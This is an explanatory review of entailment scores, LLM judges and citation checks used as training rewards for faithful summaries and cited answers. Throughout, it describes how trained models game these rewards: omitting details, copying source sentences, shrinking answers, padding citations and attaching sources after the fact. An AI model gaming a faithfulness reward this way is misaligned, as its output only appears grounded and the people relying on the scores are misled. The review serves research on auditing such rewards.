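# Entailment scores and citation checks as training rewards for faithfulness: how models game them and how to audit them

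## Faithfulness, entailment and proxy rewards

Language models often write from documents they are given, for example to summarise a news article or to answer a question from retrieved web pages with citations. A faithfulness score is an automatic estimate of whether those documents support what the model wrote. Researchers first used these scores to compare finished systems and later used them as training rewards, which make a model more likely to write whatever scores well.

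Authors use "faithfulness" to mean different properties. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve automatic scorers, treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" both for agreement with a supplied document and for agreement with world knowledge. Other authors use "faithful" to mean that the model relied on the source it cites. The narrower terms "support", "use" and "factuality" avoid this confusion.

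### Support, use and factuality

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that separates them. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two passages. Passage 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and passage 2 reads "Berlin has the best night-life". The system answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]".

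Support means that the cited or supplied source entails the claim. For citations, the literature also calls this citation correctness. Use means that the answer depended on the source, so removing the passage or changing what it says would change the answer or how the model reached it. For citations, this is called citation faithfulness, although Wallat and colleagues formally require a faithful citation to have support as well as causal influence, while use refers only to the causal influence. Factuality means that the claim is true in the world, whatever the passages say.

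Small changes to the example pull the three apart.

| Passages | Answer | Where the answer came from | Support | Use | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Berlin [1] | Passage 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| As above | Berlin [1] | Memory from training | yes | no | yes |
| As above | Berlin [2] | Memory from training | no | no | yes |
| Passage 1 names Bonn | Bonn [1] | Passage 1 | yes | yes | no |
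| Passage 1 names Bonn | Bonn [1] | Memory of an outdated text | yes | no | no |
| Passage 2 praises Munich's night-life | Munich [2] | A guess from passage 2 | no | yes | no |

The top two rows contain the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing the answer with the passages. The second row is a case of post-rationalization, in which a model produces a claim first and then attaches a plausible source.

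Real systems also produce statements that are true but unsupported by their source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. The annotators judged 26.9% of the best summariser's summaries faithful to the article, and another 7.8% unfaithful but true. Over 90% of that system's unsupported additions were wrong, so in 2020 a lack of support was a fairly good sign of falsehood. It is probably a weaker sign for models trained on more text.

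Researchers disagree about whether additions that are true but absent from the source should count as errors. Maynez and colleagues accept them when they improve the summary. *TRUE* counts them as errors, on the ground that judging whether a statement is true in the world depends on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs, whereas anyone can check the source text. Most scorers also count them as errors.

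Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a statement s as supported by a source P if a reader would affirm "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives Harrison's birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this statement, though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. Support therefore allows some inference, but how much is harder to say. The running times of three films support a claim about the total length of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only for a reader who knows that those are the three films.

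### Entailment as a test of support

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs that made the task practical for neural networks. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", while a caption about two men smiling leaves open whether they are laughing at some cats. The researchers collected four more labels for about a tenth of the pairs, and all five labels matched for only 58% of these, even though the material was simple.

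A classifier trained on such pairs outputs a probability for each label. To score support, one supplies the source as premise and the generated text as hypothesis, and reads off a single number:

score(source, text) = P(entailment | premise = source, hypothesis = text)

Entailment can be used to check a summary because everything in the summary should follow from the article. (The article need not follow from the summary, which leaves things out.) A cited claim should likewise follow from the cited passage, which serves as the premise. In the Berlin example, a working classifier gives a high entailment probability for passage 1 and a low one for passage 2, which mentions Berlin but not its status. The method requires neither a reference answer nor knowledge of whether the claim is true.

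Entailment classifiers are less reliable on long sources because they were trained on short premises. SummaC, a common remedy, splits the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pair. It then takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores.

Entailment scores measure faithfulness better than word overlap does. In the BBC study, the entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.431 with human judgements of faithfulness, against at most 0.197 for word-overlap measures. Its correlation with factuality was only 0.264, which makes sense because it doesn't check claims against anything outside the source text. *TRUE* found the same ordering on a broader set of tasks. A large NLI model averaged 81.5 and plain word overlap averaged 63.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of consistent from inconsistent texts.

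Similar averages can hide disagreement on individual claims, though. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a cited claim as supported when its entailment probability is at least 0.5, and applies two different scorers to the same 9,226 claims. The scorers passed 51.2% and 52.1% of the claims, but gave the same verdict on only 74.9%. That disagreement may be tolerable when ranking systems, but it matters much more in training, which acts on the individual verdicts.

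### Language models as judges

By 2023 researchers had found that they could prompt a general-purpose language model to judge consistency instead of using a special classifier. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT an article and a summary, explained that a summary is consistent if the article supports all the information in it, and asked for a yes or a no. They counted hedged replies such as "partially consistent" as a no. ChatGPT generally matched or beat the earlier scorers without being trained for the task, but it tended to pass summaries that shared a lot of wording with the article, whether or not the article entailed them.

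Jacovi and colleagues wanted to grade answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process). They judged that specialised classifiers either took too little text or could not do the necessary reasoning, so they averaged the verdicts of three prompted language models instead. They tested seven prompts on each judge, using a few hundred responses that humans had labelled. An unsupported claim that a scorer accepts is called a false pass. With the best prompt for each judge, GPT-4o still accepted 32% of the responses that humans had marked as ungrounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. These rates are rough because the test contained only a few dozen ungrounded responses.

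Judge models have improved since then. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same test questions and replaces the judge models. *DocScope* (2026) reports that current models agree with human labels on factual consistency with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Jacovi and colleagues because the tasks differ.

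Current prompts put the NLI question in ordinary English. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the judge a single summary sentence and the source document, asks whether the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in the sentence, and tells the judge to answer no when in doubt. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) adds a label for partial support. Its prompt includes a worked example where the context lets a tenant end a lease only after written notice but the candidate answer says the tenant may leave without notice, so the correct label is "contradicted".

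Classifiers are still used. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) damages correct answers by increasing amounts and checks whether scores fall accordingly. Prompted judges generally tracked the damage less well than the alternatives, one of which uses a language model to split the answer into sentences and an NLI classifier to label each one. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small trained checker that came close to GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Language models can also produce training data for smaller scorers. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) describes one such dataset, TrueTeacher, in which a very large language model labels pairs of documents and summaries.

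### Turning a score into training

In reinforcement learning on text, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. In each training cycle, the policy samples an answer, a scorer assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next cycle samples from the updated policy.

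Left alone, this process can drag a model a long way from fluent and useful prose. Most recipes therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model). Suppose the starting model would give a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the policy now gives it once in ten. That answer contributes log 100, or about 4.6, to the average. The coefficient β sets how much this hurts. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, combined such a penalty with an entailment reward for summaries. The penalty measures distance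 from the starting model and nothing else, so it restrains good changes along with bad ones.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one for how far its score lies above the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version as including a KL term, but some recent recipes, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave it out.

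A single false pass can make training reinforce a badly cited answer. Suppose the policy samples four answers to the Germany question, "Berlin [1]" twice, "Berlin [2]" once and "Munich [1]" once. An accurate support scorer gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two good answers receive +1 and the other two −1. If the scorer wrongly accepts "Berlin [2]", the scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The badly cited answer then moves from −1 to about +0.58, the same as the two good ones, so training makes it more likely.

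In mathematics, an automatic check can compare the final answer with a known solution. Training on rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There is usually no answer key for whether a source supports a claim, so a person or a program has to read the source and judge.

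### Why the reward is a proxy

Human annotators could judge faithfulness, but not fast enough to keep up with training. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators, trained them through pilot rounds with written justifications, and collected five judgements per item. They covered around 200 examples from each model they tested. Maynez and colleagues checked 500 of the 11,334 articles in their test set and gave cost as a reason for not checking more. A modest training run might sample eight answers to each of 10,000 questions. At five judgements per answer, it would need 400,000 judgements, about 24 times the roughly 16,800 that Rashkin and colleagues tabulate for all their tasks. Developers also cannot collect the labels once and reuse them freely, because the policy keeps changing and soon writes answers that nobody has labelled.

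So an automatic scorer takes the annotators' place, and its output is a proxy reward: a measurable score that stands in for the quality the developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In short, the policy gains on the proxy while doing worse on what the proxy stands for. They also define when this is possible. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

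J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no such reversal occurs. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but only in a restricted setting like this one, with a finite list of possible policies. They prove that when every possible mixture of behaviours is allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one is constant.

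The theorem shows that a harmful trade exists somewhere among all policies, but it gives no reason to think that a particular training run will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to practice. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this version and calls it less strict than the original.

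Maynez and colleagues warned that entailment scores "can easily be gamed", because an article always entails its own first sentence and a summariser could earn full marks by copying that sentence every time. A better classifier would not fix this, since the article does support the copied sentence. The sentence may still lack everything else a reader wants from a summary.

A support score is even less able to show whether the model used the evidence. Suppose one policy answers from memory and then finds a matching passage, and 95% of its claims are supported. Another works from the passages but misreads some, and 85% of its claims are supported. Even a scorer that judges support without error will score the first policy higher. If the developers wanted answers that depend on the evidence, the support score and their objective are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because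 they rank the two policies in opposite orders.

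## Training a summariser on an entailment score

The best-documented case of training on an entailment score is from 2023, when Roit and colleagues used one to retrain news summarisers. Their largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, is far less capable than those in use now. But they had people rate the summaries as well as scoring them automatically, so we can check how much of the rise in the score came from summaries being better supported by their source articles.

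Roit and colleagues used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues had found that the source entailed only about 20% of these reference summaries, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues first trained T5 by imitation and then continued with reinforcement learning, which needs articles but no reference summaries.

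### The reward

The scorer was an NLI classifier from *TRUE*, itself an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Its training data was Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose writers tried to fool existing classifiers. Given an article and a summary, it outputs the character "1" for entailment or "0" for anything else. For an article x and a finished summary y, the entailment reward is

r_NLI = log P("1" | premise = x, hypothesis = y)

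The policy receives this reward at the token that ends the summary and zero at every earlier token, because the classifier expects a complete sentence. A second network learns to predict the final reward from a partial summary, which helps the algorithm work out which words mattered. The full reward mixes in a KL term with weight α:

r = (1 − α) · r_NLI + α · log(π_start(y | x) ÷ π(y | x))

Here π is the policy and π_start is the summariser before reinforcement learning. The logarithm heavily penalises summaries that the entailment model confidently rejects. Raising the entailment probability from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.9 to r_NLI, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.7.

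For a reward of this form, a standard result gives the policy that would maximise its average:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · P("1" | x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

The ideal policy takes the starting model's probabilities and reweights them by a power of the entailment probability. Roit and colleagues report two main versions, a lightly regularised one with α = 0.1, where the exponent is 9, and a more heavily regularised one with α = 0.2, where it is 4. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two summaries, and their entailment probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5. The ideal policy is about 15 times as likely to write the higher-scoring summary as the other at α = 0.2, and about 470 times as likely at α = 0.1. At both settings, a summary that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless the likelier ones score very badly.

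Actual training only approximates this ideal. The two versions also used different sampling temperatures (1.0 for the lightly regularised model and 0.3 for the other), which affects how often a model outputs a word other than the most probable one. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of α.

### Scores and human ratings

The table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter models. For the "Filtered" baseline, Roit and colleagues used the same scorer without reinforcement learning. They removed the training pairs that the scorer rejected, which left 60% of the data, and trained by imitation on the rest.

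| | Imitation only | Filtered | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer pass rate (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Human: supported (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Human: captures the main idea (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Human: concise (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the reference) | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
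| Summary words also in the article (%) | 68.9 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density (roughly, average length of copied spans) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Training clearly made the summaries better supported by their sources. In the lightly regularised model, the pass rate rose by 30.7 points and the human rating by 29.3, so the human ratings reflected nearly all of the gain on the scorer. The scorer was already much more lenient than the raters before any reinforcement learning, with a gap of 36.6 points, and training widened that gap only slightly, to 38.1. The human ratings reflected less of the gain in the more heavily regularised model, which improved by 19.2 points on the scorer but only 11.7 with the raters.

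The human figures come from 100 summaries per system, each judged by three raters, and have a margin of about five points. Raters had to answer no if a summary deviated even slightly from the article. Even with this strict rule, all three agreed on whether the article supported the summary in only 60% of cases. Q², a question-answering metric not used in training, also improved, from 41.1 to 54.8.

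If the rates hold for the same set of summaries, they also give a rough estimate of false passes. Of every 100 summaries from the lightly regularised model, about 43 lacked support, and at least 38 of those must have passed the scorer. The scorer therefore passed at least 88% of the unsupported summaries. The same arithmetic gives at least 50% for the starting model. The starting model's rate could be higher, but only if the scorer also rejected many supported summaries. So the scorer probably became worse at finding the policy's errors during training, because training removed the errors it could find. Roit and colleagues note in their limitations that the policy cannot learn to avoid errors that the reward doesn't detect.

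It is hard to tell whether the drop in ROUGE reflects a loss of quality. The raters judged only 23.6% of the reference summaries to be supported, a lower share than for any of the models, so a summariser that stops inventing details will overlap less with the references.

XSum also left unusual room for improvement. On summaries of Reddit posts, the imitation-trained model already passed the scorer 94.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 99.4% with almost no change in length or ROUGE. An earlier summariser trained on human preferences passed 94.6% of the time, and its summaries averaged 37 tokens against about 27. The Reddit summaries had no human ratings, so it isn't known how much of the five-point gain from reinforcement learning was a real improvement in faithfulness.

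### What changed in the summaries

To see how the policy earned its reward, Roit and colleagues followed the more heavily regularised model's summaries of 200 articles through training. They picked out 60 cases where the scorer's verdict flipped between one checkpoint and the next, mostly from fail to pass. In 27 of these the model had simply left out a detail, such as a place or a time. In another 13 it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, so that two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became two who had "returned to Earth". The main claim changed in 16 cases. One summary first had a Nigerian official saying that Boko Haram was no longer a threat, and later had an official denying that the group was behind a mosque attack. In 8 cases the model swapped one name or detail for another. (Some summaries changed in more than one way.)

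Leaving things out is a legitimate way to make a summary better supported, since a sentence that claims less needs less evidence, but it can also deprive the reader of useful details. The raters seemed to like the shorter summaries, though they had little chance to object to omissions. They were asked whether a summary captured the main idea and whether it avoided inessential details, but not whether it kept the useful ones.

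The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, scored higher as its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Under the same settings, summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model is a better anchor because it gives low probability to uninformative summaries. That fits the formula for the ideal policy, which can only amplify what the starting model already writes. But size may not be the whole explanation, because their results also include a 220-million-parameter model, trained with different settings, whose summaries averaged 17.7 tokens.

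The trained models took more of their words from the article, but their density was below 1, which means that they seldom copied several words in a row. The copying that Maynez and colleagues had warned about therefore didn't happen. The KL term penalised copying because the starting model had learned from summaries that rarely copy.

The remaining errors were mostly small. A majority of raters judged that 39 of the lightly regularised model's 100 summaries lacked support. Of these, 28 added a local detail, such as a name, number, place or job title. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. Five other summaries contradicted the article, and another five contained major inventions. The scorer had passed most of the 28 summaries with local additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it draws on background knowledge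 and so accepts details it has seen elsewhere, even when the article lacks them. If so, training won't remove such additions, because the scorer and the policy can both draw on facts from pretraining.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

XSum summaries are one sentence long, so a single score for the whole text was good enough. In longer texts, a single score can hide an unsupported sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence summary of a four-sentence document. When an entailment classifier read both texts whole, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the third summary sentence. When it scored each summary sentence against each document sentence, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, respectively.

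Averaging these best matches gives the score for the whole summary:

score(x, y) = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ P(entailment | premise = xᵢ, hypothesis = yⱼ)

where xᵢ is a source sentence, yⱼ is a summary sentence and N is the number of summary sentences. The example scores 0.67. If the summariser deletes the third sentence, the score rises to 0.985.

Using the mean of per-sentence entailment scores as the reward makes it harder to hide an unsupported sentence among supported ones, and the individual scores show which sentence is at fault. But one unsupported sentence in a summary of ten lowers the mean by at most a tenth, and a policy can offset that loss by adding sentences that are easy to support, including filler phrases that some scorers accept regardless of the source.

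The maximum creates two further problems. First, every source sentence is another chance for the classifier to accept an unsupported claim by mistake. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, and these mistakes were independent, an unsupported claim would pass against a 33-sentence article about 28% of the time. Second, a single source sentence must support the whole claim. This favours sentences copied word for word, which will pass, over sentences that correctly combine facts from two places in the article, which may fail.

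Laban and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem by replacing the maximum with a histogram of all the scores a summary sentence receives. A small trained layer turns the histogram into one number, so a single extreme score has less effect. Across six datasets, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, where 50% is chance.

Larger source blocks help with the second problem, because two neighbouring sentences can then support a claim together. For a classifier trained on one standard NLI dataset, accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on single sentences, and to 71.2% when the source was split into blocks of two sentences. A classifier with more varied training data scored 72.1% on both whole texts and single sentences, and 73.1% when it compared each summary sentence with the full document. Splitting the source thus mattered mainly for weaker classifiers, though splitting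 only the summary still helped the stronger one a little.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues had already used the max-then-mean score as a training reward for summaries of Yahoo! Answers threads in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (2021). They first tested classifiers on 377 pairs of summary sentences, each containing one faithful and one unfaithful sentence. A classifier with 89.9% accuracy on a standard NLI benchmark ranked the faithful sentence higher in 71.9% of pairs, while one with 90.2% accuracy did so in 89.8%, so benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to the choice of scorer. Training on the entailment reward alone then raised the average score from 48.1 to 56.7. Training on a mixture of entailment, word-overlap and coverage rewards raised two annotators' faithfulness ratings from 3.72 to 4.13 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant gain on 50 threads.

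A second attempt went less well. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AnswerSumm*, combined the same entailment reward with a coverage reward on a new set of forum threads. The trained model scored 0.76, against 0.77 for a comparison model without the rewards. Both copied heavily from the threads. In the trained model's summaries, 3.9% of the words did not appear in the threads, compared with 21% in summaries by professional linguists, which scored 0.46. A policy that learned to write more like the linguists would probably have received a lower reward.

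### Scorers and rewards since 2023

Researchers still train on scores of this kind, and a few still use the 2022 classifiers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a citation reward on an NLI verifier from *TRUE*, which was also the source of Roit and colleagues' scorer. Most recent systems have replaced these classifiers, often with MiniCheck, a family of small trained checkers. *PrefixNLI* (2025) calls the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck the state of the art and uses it to compare each summary sentence with the entire source document. Because such a checker can read the whole source, the score doesn't need a maximum over source sentences, and a claim can draw on several passages. The score is still averaged over output sentences.

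Other teams train or prompt a language model to judge outputs. *HARPO* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to detect unsupported content and uses it as a reward model. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) prompts a judge to answer four yes-or-no questions about a reasoning trace, such as whether it follows the stated plan, and averages the answers into a reward. *SUMONE* (2026) prompts a judge to compare passages reconstructed from a summary with the originals, and rewards recall as well as precision.

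Systems that retrieve several documents also need a way to handle disagreement between sources. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), which uses its score to guide a search for answers rather than to train a model, penalises contradiction but keeps the best score over all the evidence. One agreeing snippet can therefore cancel a contradicting one. *EvidenceRL* (2026) keeps the strongest verdict, positive or negative, so a clear contradiction can outweigh weaker support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a correct answer only if the retrieved text entails the model's evidence claims. This stops the model from giving up support to gain accuracy, but a correct answer that wrongly passes the entailment check still earns the full accuracy reward.

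A better scorer doesn't guarantee better training. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, tested four checkers in the same medical question-answering system. One was a medical language model that scored the three NLI labels by their log-probabilities. It labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, so nearly every answer got the same support reward and the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Much of this came from a setting that cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens. Increasing the limit to 768 raised the share of claims marked as entailed from 0% to 35.7%.

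At the other extreme, GPT-4o-mini as checker accepted 86.1% of claims, and the policy cut its answers from 394 characters to 130. With a small classifier trained on clinical NLI data, which accepted 54.0%, the policy produced answers of about the same quality without the collapse in length. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better than a strong one. Their evidence is weak, because they ran each configuration once and the difference in answer quality (0.600 against 0.591 on a similarity measure) is within the noise. The advice to look at a checker's verdicts on the policy's own outputs before training is still sound.

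Copying, which Roit and colleagues hardly saw, has turned up in newer models. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages, using the share of sentences that MiniCheck accepts as the reward. They write this reward as

R = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences copied from the passages, and s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied sentences and of the model's own. In one set of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, against 12.2% of the rest. At those rates a model that switched entirely from writing to copying would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without becoming any more reliable in its own words.

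Training on this reward with GRPO and no KL penalty raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of supported sentences from 87.1% to 98.9% on one question set. But the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. They contained 27.6% of the expected short answers, down from 45.5%. Part of the difference from 2023 is probably that Qwen already copied more than a third of its text before training, so there was already plenty of copying for the reward to reinforce. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers still got shorter and the model refused more questions.

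Giving each sentence its own reward didn't solve the problem either, because copied sentences still received full credit. Pham and colleagues therefore reward only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that are supported by the passages. They also returned to a logarithmic reward. A sentence with support probability p receives 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5 if p is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so a sentence that barely passes receives almost nothing. When they replaced this with a pass-or-fail reward, error rates rose on all five test sets.

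With the full method, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38% across four models and five test sets, as scored by a judge not used in training. Human annotators found a smaller improvement. On 250 questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they marked 24.8% of its sentences as unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. The method's copying test only matches strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer.

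## Turning citation checks into a reward

When an answer has citations, a scorer can check each claim against the passages it cites, instead of comparing the whole answer with everything the model retrieved. It can also check whether each citation helps support the claim. By 2024 researchers were using these checks as training rewards.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions from retrieved passages and cite the passages by number. Many later citation scores borrow its definitions. ALCE judges support with an NLI classifier from *TRUE*. Let φ(C, s) be 1 if the classifier finds that the passages in C, joined into one text, entail the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A sentence s with cited passages C scores

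recall(s) = φ(C, s)

and a sentence without citations scores 0. A citation c on that sentence scores

precision(c) = 1 if φ(C, s) = 1 and either φ({c}, s) = 1 or φ(C without c, s) = 0

and 0 otherwise. So a citation counts only if its sentence has support, and then only if the passage supports the sentence alone or the other passages fail to support it without this one. Citation recall is the average of the first score over sentences, and citation precision is the average of the second over citations.

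Suppose the system in the Germany example had answered "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1][2]". The two passages together entail the sentence, so citation recall is 100%. Passage 1 entails it alone and scores 1 for precision. Passage 2, about night-life, doesn't entail it and isn't needed, so it scores 0, and citation precision is 50%. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports the harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1, here 67%. ALCE scores correctness separately, by checking how much of the expected answer the response contains, but none of its measures tests whether the system used the cited passages to produce its answer.

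ALCE's verdicts matched human labels in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. It caught 82.3% of the cases where annotators found the citations insufficient and passed the rest. Annotators also accepted about a third of the citations that it flagged as irrelevant. Many of these errors occur because the classifier has no label for partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with two claims, where one passage supports both and another supports only the second. ALCE treats the second passage as redundant, though it is reasonable to cite. Rewarding ALCE's precision could therefore train a policy to drop corroborating sources like this one. *ALiiCE* also notes that the joined passages can exceed the classifier's input limit, so the evidence may not reach it.

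*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) was an early attempt to train on such scores. It rewards parts of an answer separately instead of giving one reward for the whole. It uses these rewards in reinforcement learning and in rejection sampling, where a model writes several answers and trains on the best. The evaluation uses ALCE's recall and precision, along with measures of correctness and, on one dataset, factuality. When the reward and the test use the same definition of support, the test can't detect errors that the definition misses.

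### The DR Tulu reward

Deep research agents search many times before they write a long report with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent of this kind, which they first released in November 2025. They started from the open model Qwen3-8B, had it imitate about 16,000 research sessions generated mostly by GPT-5, and then trained it with GRPO. Each search returns text snippets with identifiers, and the model cites them in its report by wrapping a claim in a tag that names one or more identifiers.

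The citation reward is

r = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · V

where F is the average over claims of a score for support and relevance, and V is the share of cited identifiers that resolve, meaning that they match a snippet the agent retrieved. If the answer cites nothing, V is 0. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, makes the judgements behind F.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted this reward to train another agent from the same base model. They changed some details and published their judge prompts, which show how lenient some steps can be.

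### Finding the claims and looking up the sources

To score an answer, a program first has to split it into claims. Zhu and colleagues treat each tagged span as one claim with its citations, and the text outside the tags as uncited claims. The policy therefore decides where a cited claim starts and ends, and nothing checks that the tagged words contain the point a reader will take away.

For example, in one DR Tulu answer, the conclusion that a gene variant most likely causes disease through a gain of function is outside the tags. The tags that follow contain easier statements, such as that a public database classifies the variant as pathogenic. A judge could pass all the tagged statements without checking whether they justify the conclusion. Reinforcement learning may not have created this pattern, because it also appears in a GPT-5 session that Shao and colleagues print from their imitation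 data. But a reward that checks only tagged text against sources does little to discourage it.

A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. The prompt used by Zhu and colleagues exempts introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations. The exemption for summaries is the riskiest, because a summary can assert more than the claims it summarizes. At this step, the judge sees the question, the full answer and the sentence, but none of the sources.

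The program then looks up the identifiers. This catches invented references, but an identifier that resolves shows only that some search returned that snippet. The snippet might come from an unreliable page, misrepresent the page it comes from, or have nothing to do with the claim. V also depends only on the identifiers in the answer, so a long report with a single citation gets the full 0.4 if that citation is valid.

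Zhu and colleagues made this part of the reward more demanding. They multiply the share of valid identifiers by the share of tagged spans that are long enough to be meaningful, which requires at least four words or similar units and 18 characters. They then multiply the result by

0.7 + 0.1 · d + 0.2 · n

where d is higher when citations are spread evenly through the text and n rises with the number of distinct valid sources, up to six. The length test discourages tagging single words. The other two terms reward appearance, and a report that needs only two sources can score higher by citing four more.

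### Judging support and relevance

If a claim has several citations, the program joins the snippets into one text, and the judge rates how well that text supports the claim. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Pooling the evidence makes sense because a claim may combine facts from two papers, and ALCE does the same for recall. But pooling also hides which snippet supports the claim. A reader may have to go through five sources to find the one that matters, yet the reward is the same as for a single well-chosen citation.

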